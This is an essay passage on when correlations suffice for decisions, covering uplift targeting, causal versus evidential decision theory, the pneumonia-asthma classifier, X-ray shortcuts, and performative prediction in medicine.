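For example, B stays with probability 0.85 after getting the discount, so the expected value is 0.85 × $100 − $10 = $75. A classifier trained to predict who will leave would rank A first, since A is twice as likely to leave. But the discount barely changes A's chance of staying, so offering it to A would lose the company $8 on average, while offering it to B would gain $5.

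The classifier's prediction could be perfectly accurate and still lead the company to the wrong customer. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, make the same point, that companies should aim for the customers whom an incentive will cause to stay, not those most likely to leave. (Field trials have compared the two approaches.)

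Past records of how many customers left after getting a discount may not supply the probabilities in the table, because staff may have given discounts mainly to people who had called to cancel.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

Some decisions seem to require only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely it is to rain.

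They separate the two kinds of problem with a little calculus. Let a be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is then

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. An umbrella is worth more when it rains, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂a, the effect of the action on the rain, and estimating that effect requires causal inference. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the second term is zero for them. For rain dances, the first term is zero because dancing could help a farmer only by bringing rain.

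The umbrella decision is the best counterexample to the idea that choosing an action takes causal knowledge, but it works only because we already know what umbrellas do. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the payoff function. If getting wet is as bad as losing $10 and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $2, it makes sense to take one when the chance of rain is above 20%. That rule depends on umbrellas keeping people dry and not causing rain. Someone who had never seen an umbrella, and had only a record of who carried one and who got wet, might find that people with umbrellas got wet more often, because people carry them on rainy days.

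The same is true of a more serious example in the paper. About 500,000 people a year on Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly, get a new hip or knee. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is largely wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of those in the tenth that the model rated most at risk. They estimate that giving those operations to other eligible patients would prevent about 10,500 futile ones a year.

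The model only predicts deaths, but the recommendation also relies on medical knowledge about the operation, including that it improves life for as long as the patient lives. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also considered whether the patients most at risk of dying might gain the most from a new joint, and found no sign of this in how often patients had sought treatment for joint pain. Without such knowledge, a list of patients who are likely to die would not show who should have surgery.

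### How much does one need to know about effects?

You often don't need to know the exact size of an effect to choose the right action. Fernández-Loría and Provost imagine a company that wants to send an offer to every customer whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. Suppose the offer would raise one customer's chance by 3 points. If a model estimates 12 points, the company correctly sends the offer even though the estimate is off by 9. With an estimate of 0.5 points, which is off by only 2.5, the company would wrongly withhold it.

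For the same reason, data with a confounder can still be useful. If advertisers have shown their ads mainly to people who were likely to buy anyway, the data will exaggerate the ads' effect. This does no harm if it only raises estimates for customers who should see the ad and whose estimates are already above the threshold. A company may also have far more of this data than it could afford to get from experiments, and the larger amount can reduce chance errors enough to outweigh the bias.

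Fernández-Loría and Provost go further and argue that a company may not need to estimate effects at all. If the people most likely to buy are also the people an ad influences most, ranking them by how likely they are to buy puts them in the right order. On one large advertising dataset, a model trained only on people who hadn't seen the ad did at least as well as one trained to estimate the ad's effect.

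But the company needs a reason to think the two rankings agree. They disagree for customers A and B, and the company couldn't tell this from the predicted chances of leaving. So choosing well may take less causal knowledge than estimating every effect, but it takes some, even if that knowledge comes from an earlier experiment or from common sense.

### Should we treat our own actions as evidence?

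Some philosophers think the "do" should not be in the formula for expected value. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a) instead. The best act is the one we would be most pleased to learn we had done. Causal decision theorists hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, that the probabilities of outcomes should depend on acts causally and not merely evidentially.

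The two theories seem to disagree about an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and Susan values smoking at 1 and getting cancer at −100. If we use conditional probabilities, the expected value is 1 − 30 = −29 for smoking and −5 for not smoking, so by this calculation she should not smoke.

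To a causal decision theorist, abstaining from smoking to avoid cancer is like jamming the barometer needle to stop a storm. Susan already has the lesion or doesn't, and her choice can't change that. If p is her chance of getting cancer, smoking is worth 1 − 100p and not smoking is worth −100p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is.

Ellery Eells and others defended the evidential theory by denying that it implies Susan should give up smoking. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", and Susan can notice whether she has it. Once she knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. P(cancer | smoke, urge) then equals P(cancer | don't smoke, urge), so under both theories she should smoke. In the causal graph, the urge blocks the path from smoking back through the lesion to cancer, just as stone size did for kidney surgery.

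This works only if Susan can notice every way the lesion affects her choice. In *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines that the lesion also weakens people's ability to resist the urge to smoke. Choosing to smoke would then be further evidence of the lesion, even to someone who knew all about Susan's desires. This participant thinks she should not smoke in that case. Another replies that she still should, because choosing to smoke would still not cause cancer.

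Arif Ahmed, who has argued against causal decision theory, also rejects the tickle defence. In *Causation and Decision* (2010), as summarised on PhilPapers, he objects that the defence makes the theory's advice unstable in cases where the right act is obvious. He concludes that people making a decision should sometimes regard the past, not just the future, as subject to their choice.

The disagreement is harder to avoid in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. Someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy has already put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If we use conditional probabilities, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is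 worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, and whatever they are, the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the closed one.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, argue that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each possible act, what would happen if they did it. A player in Newcomb's problem might answer, "If I took only the closed box, it would have a million in it, because the predictor would have foreseen that." People do sometimes reason backwards from an act to its past in this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep who says, "If I had got up at 6, I would have gone to bed at 10." But the essay grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they mean a conditional that excludes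 such reasoning. An intervention also excludes it, since it leaves the past as it was.

In David Lewis's slightly different version of the causal theory, we list the hypotheses about how outcomes depend on what we do, work out how good each act would be under each one, and weight the results by how likely the hypotheses are. Cartwright noticed that her formula for effective strategies had the same structure as one Brian Skyrms had proposed for Newcomb's problem.

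Evidential decision theorists point out that people who take only the closed box usually walk away rich, while people who take both usually don't. Causal decision theorists reply that the money was already in the closed box when the first group chose, so each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both. Neither side has found an argument that persuades the other.

The causal theory also has awkward cases, as *Egan and Agents* explains. In one by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, so pressing it seems right under the causal theory. But he also believes that only a psychopath would press such a button. According to the PhilArchive summary of *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed later described a case in which the theory violates the principles that motivated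 it.

Which theory is right matters less for ordinary decisions. An evidential decision theorist in Cartwright's position wouldn't buy the TIAA policy to live longer, because she would already know her job and her health, and would learn nothing new about either by buying it. On either theory, her decision depends on how likely she is, in her particular situation, to live long if she buys the policy, and not on the average for all policyholders.

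### Deciding, blaming and regretting

Gibbard and Harper use counterfactuals to answer what Pearl calls intervention questions, and Dawid argued in 2000 that making a decision doesn't require more than answers to such questions. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid restates the view that we seem to need some counterfactual reasoning to judge what caused a past outcome, but not to assess what an intervention will do.

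Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a large trial shows that 3% of people like Juanita, one of these women, develop diabetes if they take the drug and 2% do if they don't. When she is deciding whether to take it, these two figures are all she needs to know about the risk of diabetes.

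Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, the court wants to know whether she would have developed it but for the drug. Out of every 100 people like her, three develop diabetes with the drug. At least one of the three does so because of it, since only two people would have developed diabetes without it. But it could be all three, if the drug also protects two others who would otherwise have become ill. So the chance that the drug caused Juanita's diabetes could be anything from 1/3 to 1. A court that asks whether this is more likely than not can't get an answer from the trial. (The real case ended in favour of the manufacturer, Pfizer.)

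The court also has to decide which alternative to consider. Juanita took 80 mg of Lipitor a day, and the court could compare that with taking 40 mg or none. Dawid and Musio describe an odder problem in lawsuits that American states brought against tobacco companies to recover what smokers' illnesses had cost them. If the companies had told people earlier how dangerous smoking was, many would have quit and lived longer, and their health care might have cost the states even more. The states' claim seems to make sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what to keep the same as a matter of imagination rather than science.

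Regret is similar. If Mary wishes she had played a 4 in the dice game, the relevant probability is 2/3, which takes her loss into account, but when she plays again it is 1/2.

Avoiding harm may require counterfactual knowledge. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments with the same recovery rate for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. The first saves 60% of the patients who would otherwise die and has no effect on the rest, so 80% recover and nobody is harmed. The second cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, regardless of how they would have done without it. Half of those it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. A doctor who cares only about how many patients survive can choose either treatment. One who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one has a reason to prefer the first, but needs counterfactual knowledge to know that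 it harms fewer patients.

The doctor couldn't tell from a trial which treatment is which, as with the treatment that reverses every outcome, because a trial doesn't show how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are related, as *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) notes. Some statisticians therefore define harm by comparing how well groups of patients do with and without a treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) includes a proof that this definition and the counterfactual one detect harm in exactly the same cases, and argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary here. The proof concerns what trial results can establish, and in this example they don't establish that either treatment does harm. But a surgeon who knows that an operation sometimes punctures a healthy artery has evidence besides trial results, and may reasonably take it into account.

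### Doubts about how useful causal knowledge is

The philosopher James Woodward holds that "X causes Y" means roughly that Y would change under some intervention on X. He thinks this view, known as interventionism, explains why causal knowledge is useful to people who have to act. Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, argues that interventionism doesn't explain this. A woman decides to take aspirin because she has a fever. Having a fever now also makes her more likely to have one in an hour, whatever she takes. Her decision therefore depends on something that affects the outcome in another way, so it isn't an intervention, and neither was the sailor's pushing the needle down when the pressure fell. If "aspirin relieves fever" is a claim about what happens under interventions, it doesn't strictly imply anything about what will happen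 when she takes aspirin for her fever.

Marcellesi points out that Cartwright's 1979 account doesn't have this problem, because it requires aspirin to help in every situation, including when someone already has a fever. An interventionist could add the assumption that aspirin has the same effect on a feverish person whether she chooses to take it or is assigned it by a coin toss. This is plausible for aspirin, and doctors make a similar assumption whenever they apply trial results, but it is false for some policies.

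Cartwright later came to see this as a serious problem. In *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009), she calls her 1979 argument badly flawed and says that causal laws are "not an especially good guide" to effective strategies. Her earlier condition shows whether A causes R by comparing cases in which everything else stays the same, but when people introduce A to get R, other things usually change too.

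Her example is class sizes. Tennessee tried smaller classes in a programme that began in 1985, and test scores improved. California later cut class sizes quickly and statewide, but reading scores didn't improve as hoped. Halving class sizes takes twice as many teachers and classrooms, and California couldn't find enough good ones in time. Poor teaching and poor facilities offset the benefit of small classes.

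A policy can also break the causal law it relies on. The economist Robert Lucas argued that economic regularities come from the decisions of many individuals, who may decide differently once a government tries to exploit those regularities. Even reliable causal laws tend to hold only locally. Pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster because of how the car's parts fit together, but most levers don't speed up whatever they're attached to.

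Many philosophers respond that we should rely on causal relations that are invariant, meaning that they still hold when we act on them. Cartwright replies in *Causality, Invariance, and Policy* that any relation that stays the same when we act will give correct predictions, whether or not it is causal. For example, if someone could lower the air pressure over a region, the barometer needle would still be correlated with storms, and a person could still use it to predict the weather.

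This is right, but the same correlation fails when someone pushes the needle with a finger. Someone who hasn't tried both actions can tell which one will preserve the correlation only by knowing that pressure moves the needle and brings the storms. Cartwright's doubts are therefore most damaging to using single causal laws, such as "smaller classes raise test scores", without knowing what makes them true. She too recommends finding out how the underlying arrangement works. If small classes helped in Tennessee because good teachers had more time for each child, someone who knew this could have predicted that the policy would do less in a state running out of good teachers.

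## What happens when a classifier's correlations are used to make decisions?

California had the results of Tennessee's trial, but hospitals and companies often act on less evidence, such as a classifier's estimate of who is likely to die or cancel a contract. An accurate estimate can still lead to a bad decision. A well-known example comes from an attempt to save money on pneumonia care.

### Asthma and pneumonia

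In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes one of the programs, which learned rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

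The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher. The program had in effect estimated P(death | asthma) for people who got intensive care, but the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). If a hospital had followed the rule, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

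The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which store what they learn in many numbers that people can't easily interpret. The AUC, a common measure of model performance, is here the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

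The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They knew ways to correct the network for asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care.

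About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, using 46 facts about each. On another 4,352 patients set aside for testing, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

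Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because they had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Correcting the weight for asthma would, if anything, have made the test score worse. People found the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Readable models make such errors easier to find, but only if the reader knows enough about the subject to recognize them. Chest pain is a harder case than asthma, and Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating it before changing the model.

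### An X-ray that gives away the hospital

The care that asthmatic patients received did at least affect whether they lived. Classifiers can also rely on features that have nothing to do with the patient's health. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new patients:

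| Where the test images came from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and the NIH, mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored no lower in Indiana than at Mount Sinai alone, where it had trained. Its score on the mixed images was much higher because most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped a lot in predicting the disease. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the same mixture. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospital systems. One clue was the small label that marks the left or right side of the body.

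Researchers call a feature like this label a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data, but for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. In a causal graph, the hospital is a common cause of the label's appearance and the rate of pneumonia among patients, much as air pressure causes both the low needle and the storm. Moving the classifier to Indiana is a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ from the training conditions, and the label no longer helps there.

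To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built several artificial groups of 20,000 patients. Half of the patients in each group came from each hospital system, and 5% of every group had pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common in both halves, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the original hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one half, the network did better on new patients from the original hospitals, but no better in Indiana.

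The results are less clear-cut for networks trained at a single hospital system. They did significantly worse when trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, or the reverse, but not when tested at Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain. For the network in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often taking images of infected and uninfected people from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that such networks relied on text markers and patient positioning, and did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

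A classifier can score lower on a new group of patients for reasons other than a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network's AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period. The disease, the patients or the way doctors labelled the images might have changed.

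Zech's networks are old, so we can't infer from their failures how often today's medical models use shortcuts. But a high score at the hospitals that supplied the training images would be weak evidence that a newer model avoids shortcuts, since Zech's network also scored high on images from its training hospitals. Testing a model at other hospitals, and within each hospital separately, is more informative.

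### Who is worth contacting?

Even a model that uses no shortcuts may predict the wrong thing for the decision at hand. As the example of customers A and B showed, the people most likely to leave a company are not necessarily the ones a discount would keep. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to test whether companies lose much by ignoring this difference.

In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes the method. A company makes the offer to a random part of a pilot group, estimates how strongly different kinds of customers respond, and then makes the offer only to customers likely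 to respond well. Choosing customers this way, rather than by their risk of leaving, reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

An offer can backfire like this by reminding people what they are paying. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a phone company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of a control group. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the study covered 65,000 people in South America, and Ascarza thinks the message was a "wake-up call" for some of them.

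*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) examined a subscription company that contacted every customer whose predicted chance of staying fell below a fixed score. A randomised experiment showed that customers with very low scores reacted badly to the messages. The researchers used the experiment to derive a new policy, which kept more customers while contacting only 6.47% of them, far fewer than the old policy did.

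Contacting people at high risk sometimes works. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial in which a telecommunications company selected some of the customers likely to leave for a phone call. Being selected lowered the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The trial doesn't show whether calling other customers would have worked better.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compare several ways of choosing whom to contact. American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, the City University of New York randomly chose half of 25,167 community college students to get extra emails and texts reminding them to renew by the end of June. The reminders increased the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. (In a larger trial the next year, the share went from 38% to 50%.)

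Suppose the university could send reminders to only half the students. Because the trial was randomised, Athey and colleagues could use the 2017 results to estimate how well different choices would have worked:

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | About half |
| Those with the largest effect, as estimated by a flexible machine learning method | 68% |
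| Those with the largest effect, as estimated by a simple formula based on their predicted chance of filing | 75% |

Sending reminders to the students least likely to file would have been worse than choosing students at random, even though those students had the most room to improve. Many of them were probably also unlikely to be persuaded by a text message. Some had already dropped out, and reminders had less effect on those who had.

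The formula in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5 (an invented figure), a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 60%, a gain of 10 points. A student with a 5% chance rises only to about 7%, and one with a 95% chance only to about 97%. So the university should favour students whose chance of filing is near 50%.

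Reminding the students most likely to file would also have worked well. When the university could remind a large share of students, this worked better than the flexible method, which tried to estimate the effects of reminders directly. Those effects are hard to estimate because nobody sees the same student both with and without a reminder, while the chance of filing without one is much easier to predict. This result supports Fernández-Loría and Provost's argument that a good prediction can be more useful than a noisy estimate of an effect.

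But before the trial, it would have been just as reasonable to reverse the ranking and start with the students least likely to file. Athey and colleagues could tell which ranking was better only because the university had run an experiment. The formula also needed the experiment, but only to estimate one number about the effect of reminders.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about people can change how they behave or how others treat them, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. People's responses make some of these predictions come true and others fail, as when an app predicts that a road will be empty and drivers crowd onto it.

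In medicine, a prediction that makes itself come true can conceal the harm it does. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients who are likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict who will survive six months. The model learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. With some invented numbers, the outcomes might be:

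| | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |

Everyone in the old records had radiotherapy, so the model correctly predicts a 60% chance of survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%. Patients with fast tumours no longer get radiotherapy, which would have helped them live longer, and 20 more patients die within six months. Patients with slow tumours still get it, though it doesn't extend their lives.

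Meanwhile, the model seems to have improved. If it ranks slow tumours above fast ones, its AUC has risen from 0.60, when everyone got treatment, to 0.71 under the new policy, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Anyone who judged the policy by this score would call it a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and now decides whom to treat using a model that sorts patients into two groups. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital withdraws it from the group with the worse outlook, the model's AUC can't fall, no matter how accurate the model was to begin with.

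The opposite can happen too. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack, and that doctors use a model to give a preventive drug to the high-risk group. If the drug reduces heart attacks in that group from 30 to 10, both groups have the same risk and the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.5. Someone who looked only at the score might withdraw a model that had helped prevent 20 heart attacks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the point of predicting an illness is sometimes to prevent it.

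Checking whether the predicted percentages are right doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model stops being calibrated once the hospital uses it, since only 20% of patients with fast tumours now survive. But the heart attack model also stops being calibrated, even though using it saved people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if using it makes no difference to patients, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

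### Why retraining can make the harm permanent

Engineers often retrain a model on newer data when it becomes inaccurate. If the hospital does this, the new model will predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast tumours. The hospital will still withhold radiotherapy from these patients and 20% of them will survive, so the model will be calibrated.

Perdomo and colleagues call this situation performative stability. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining would not change it. Much of their paper is about when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Stability may be good news for an engineer, because the model stops going out of date, but in the example it means that the data now include the harm.

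A more ambitious aim is to find the model with the smallest error on the outcomes it brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the standard definition of this error, known as performative risk:

PR(h) = E<sub>(x, y) ~ D(h)</sub> [ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here h is the model, D(h) is the distribution of cases that results from using it, ℓ measures the error of the prediction h(x) when the outcome is y, and E means the average. An ordinary measure of error uses a fixed distribution in place of D(h).

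Minimizing performative risk doesn't save the patients either. If ℓ is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and a share q of patients survive when the model predicts p, the average error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Predicting 20% for fast tumours leaves these patients untreated, and 20% survive, so the error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. To get them treated, the model would have to predict a survival chance above 50%. Only 40% would then survive, so the error would be more than 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.25. The model with the smallest performative risk leaves them untreated because outcomes are easier to predict when 20% survive than when 40% do.

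Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering pushes the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Neither necessarily makes outcomes better for the people concerned.

Doctors face this problem without computers too. When they predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) worry that if the prediction was wrong, the death hides the mistake and later doctors can't learn from it.

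*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A hospital might reasonably refuse this costly and risky treatment to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%, and a model might put people who have had a stem-cell transplant in that group. If the machines later improve, these patients might do well on them, but the hospital won't find out because it never gives them the treatment.

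*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one possible remedy, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This leaves fewer cases to learn from. In the cancer example it would help for a while, because the old records include treated patients, but those records get older every year.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, use the model and others don't. Comparing how the two groups' patients fare measures the effect of using the model, whatever its AUC. They also reviewed guidance from the American and European medicines regulators and found that it mostly concerned monitoring predictive performance, which wouldn't detect the harm in the radiotherapy example.

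Economists know a closely related problem as the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas published in 1976. Past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, so a government might raise inflation to reduce unemployment. But the pattern may exist only because inflation sometimes surprises people, for instance when employers see their prices rise, think their own products have become more popular and hire more staff. Once people expect the government to raise inflation, they factor it into wages and prices, and unemployment no longer falls. The pattern changes here because people anticipate the policy, whereas in the radiotherapy example it changes because doctors treat patients differently. In both cases, the old data doesn't show what will happen when someone acts on it.

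### When is a correlation enough?

Many uses of classifiers have none of these problems, because whether a pattern is useful or dangerous depends on the decision. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the pneumonia model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer predicting how many customers will die of pneumonia should count asthma as lowering the risk, because asthmatic customers will keep getting intensive care.

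The insurer can rely on the correlation as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way and the insurer's calculations don't affect that treatment. If the insurer stopped paying for "low-risk" patients' intensive care, it would be in the same position as a hospital that sends them home.

As with the umbrella, a good prediction is enough when people already know what their action does. A radiologist who uses a classifier to decide which X-rays to look at first knows that finding pneumonia sooner usually helps. But shortcuts could still spoil the ranking. A classifier that only recognises Mount Sinai's images won't help a radiologist there decide which to open first.

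It may be hard to tell whether conditions are stable and whether anyone's behaviour depends on the predictions. The university's student-aid trial is encouraging because it showed that one well-designed experiment can make an ordinary prediction a good guide to action. The university could then use predicted chances of filing to choose whom to remind, as long as students kept responding in much the same way.

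### Training on what stays the same

Some researchers have tried to make classifiers ignore unreliable correlations from the start. Suppose a shadow on the lung indicates the right diagnosis 75% of the time at every hospital, while a marker on the film does so 95% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, so the classifier will rely heavily on the marker, which is the better guide at both hospitals. But the marker's reliability varies, which suggests that its connection with the disease is an accident of how each hospital works and that it might not help at all at a third.

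Methods that train for invariance use this variation. The best-known method, invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al., 2019), searches for a way of describing the images that makes the same classifier the best possible one at every hospital in the training data. In the example, this description should keep the shadow and drop the marker. The classifier is then somewhat less accurate at the first two hospitals but more reliable at the third.

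Researchers have struggled to show that this idea helps in practice. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods designed to work under new conditions, including this one, on seven collections of images. None did clearly better than ordinary training when they tuned all of them with equal care. The images were not medical, and later methods may do better. One difficulty is that a few hospitals may not differ enough to reveal which patterns are unreliable. If the marker were right 95% of the time at both hospitals, the data would contain no evidence that it was unreliable.

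Choosing the training data carefully is a simpler approach. Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in the training data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, so recognising the hospital no longer helped to predict the disease. A network trained on this data in the ordinary way did about as well on patients in Indiana as on new patients from the original hospitals. But they could do this because they already suspected the shortcut.

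Training for invariance would probably not have caught the asthma rule. If doctors at every hospital send asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma goes with a lower risk of death at every hospital, and the pattern looks as stable as any real effect. The pattern would break down only if hospitals started sending these patients home, and a computer can't learn that from the records of hospitals that never did.

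## What separates making a claim from giving a trained response?

A doctor who says that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly must be ready to defend the claim, narrow it or take it back if a colleague asks whether it would still be true if the patient went home. The program that learned the same rule from hospital records only output the rule. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tried to explain what a person making a claim does that such a program does not. On their account, understanding almost any claim, even one that mentions no causes, involves some knowledge of how things would be if circumstances were different.

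### The parrot and the thermostat

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would say it. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees may likewise be as reliable as a person who says "It's cold" at that temperature. Brandom says the parrot, the thermostat and the person all have reliable differential responsive dispositions, meaning that each dependably responds in one way to a certain kind of thing and in another way to everything else. Such dispositions are very common, and even a lump of iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

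In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars distinguishes the person from the parrot by the place the person's words have in reasoning. Someone who says "That's red" treats it as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" and as entailing "That's coloured". The parrot does none of this. If its trainer also taught it to say "That's green" at the sight of the same red ball, it would not notice any conflict. Brandom finds it uninformative to say that the person is aware of the colour and the parrot isn't, because we would still have to explain what kind of awareness we mean.

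If this is right, nobody can have only one concept, because using "red" as a concept requires having other concepts that it excludes, follows from or entails.

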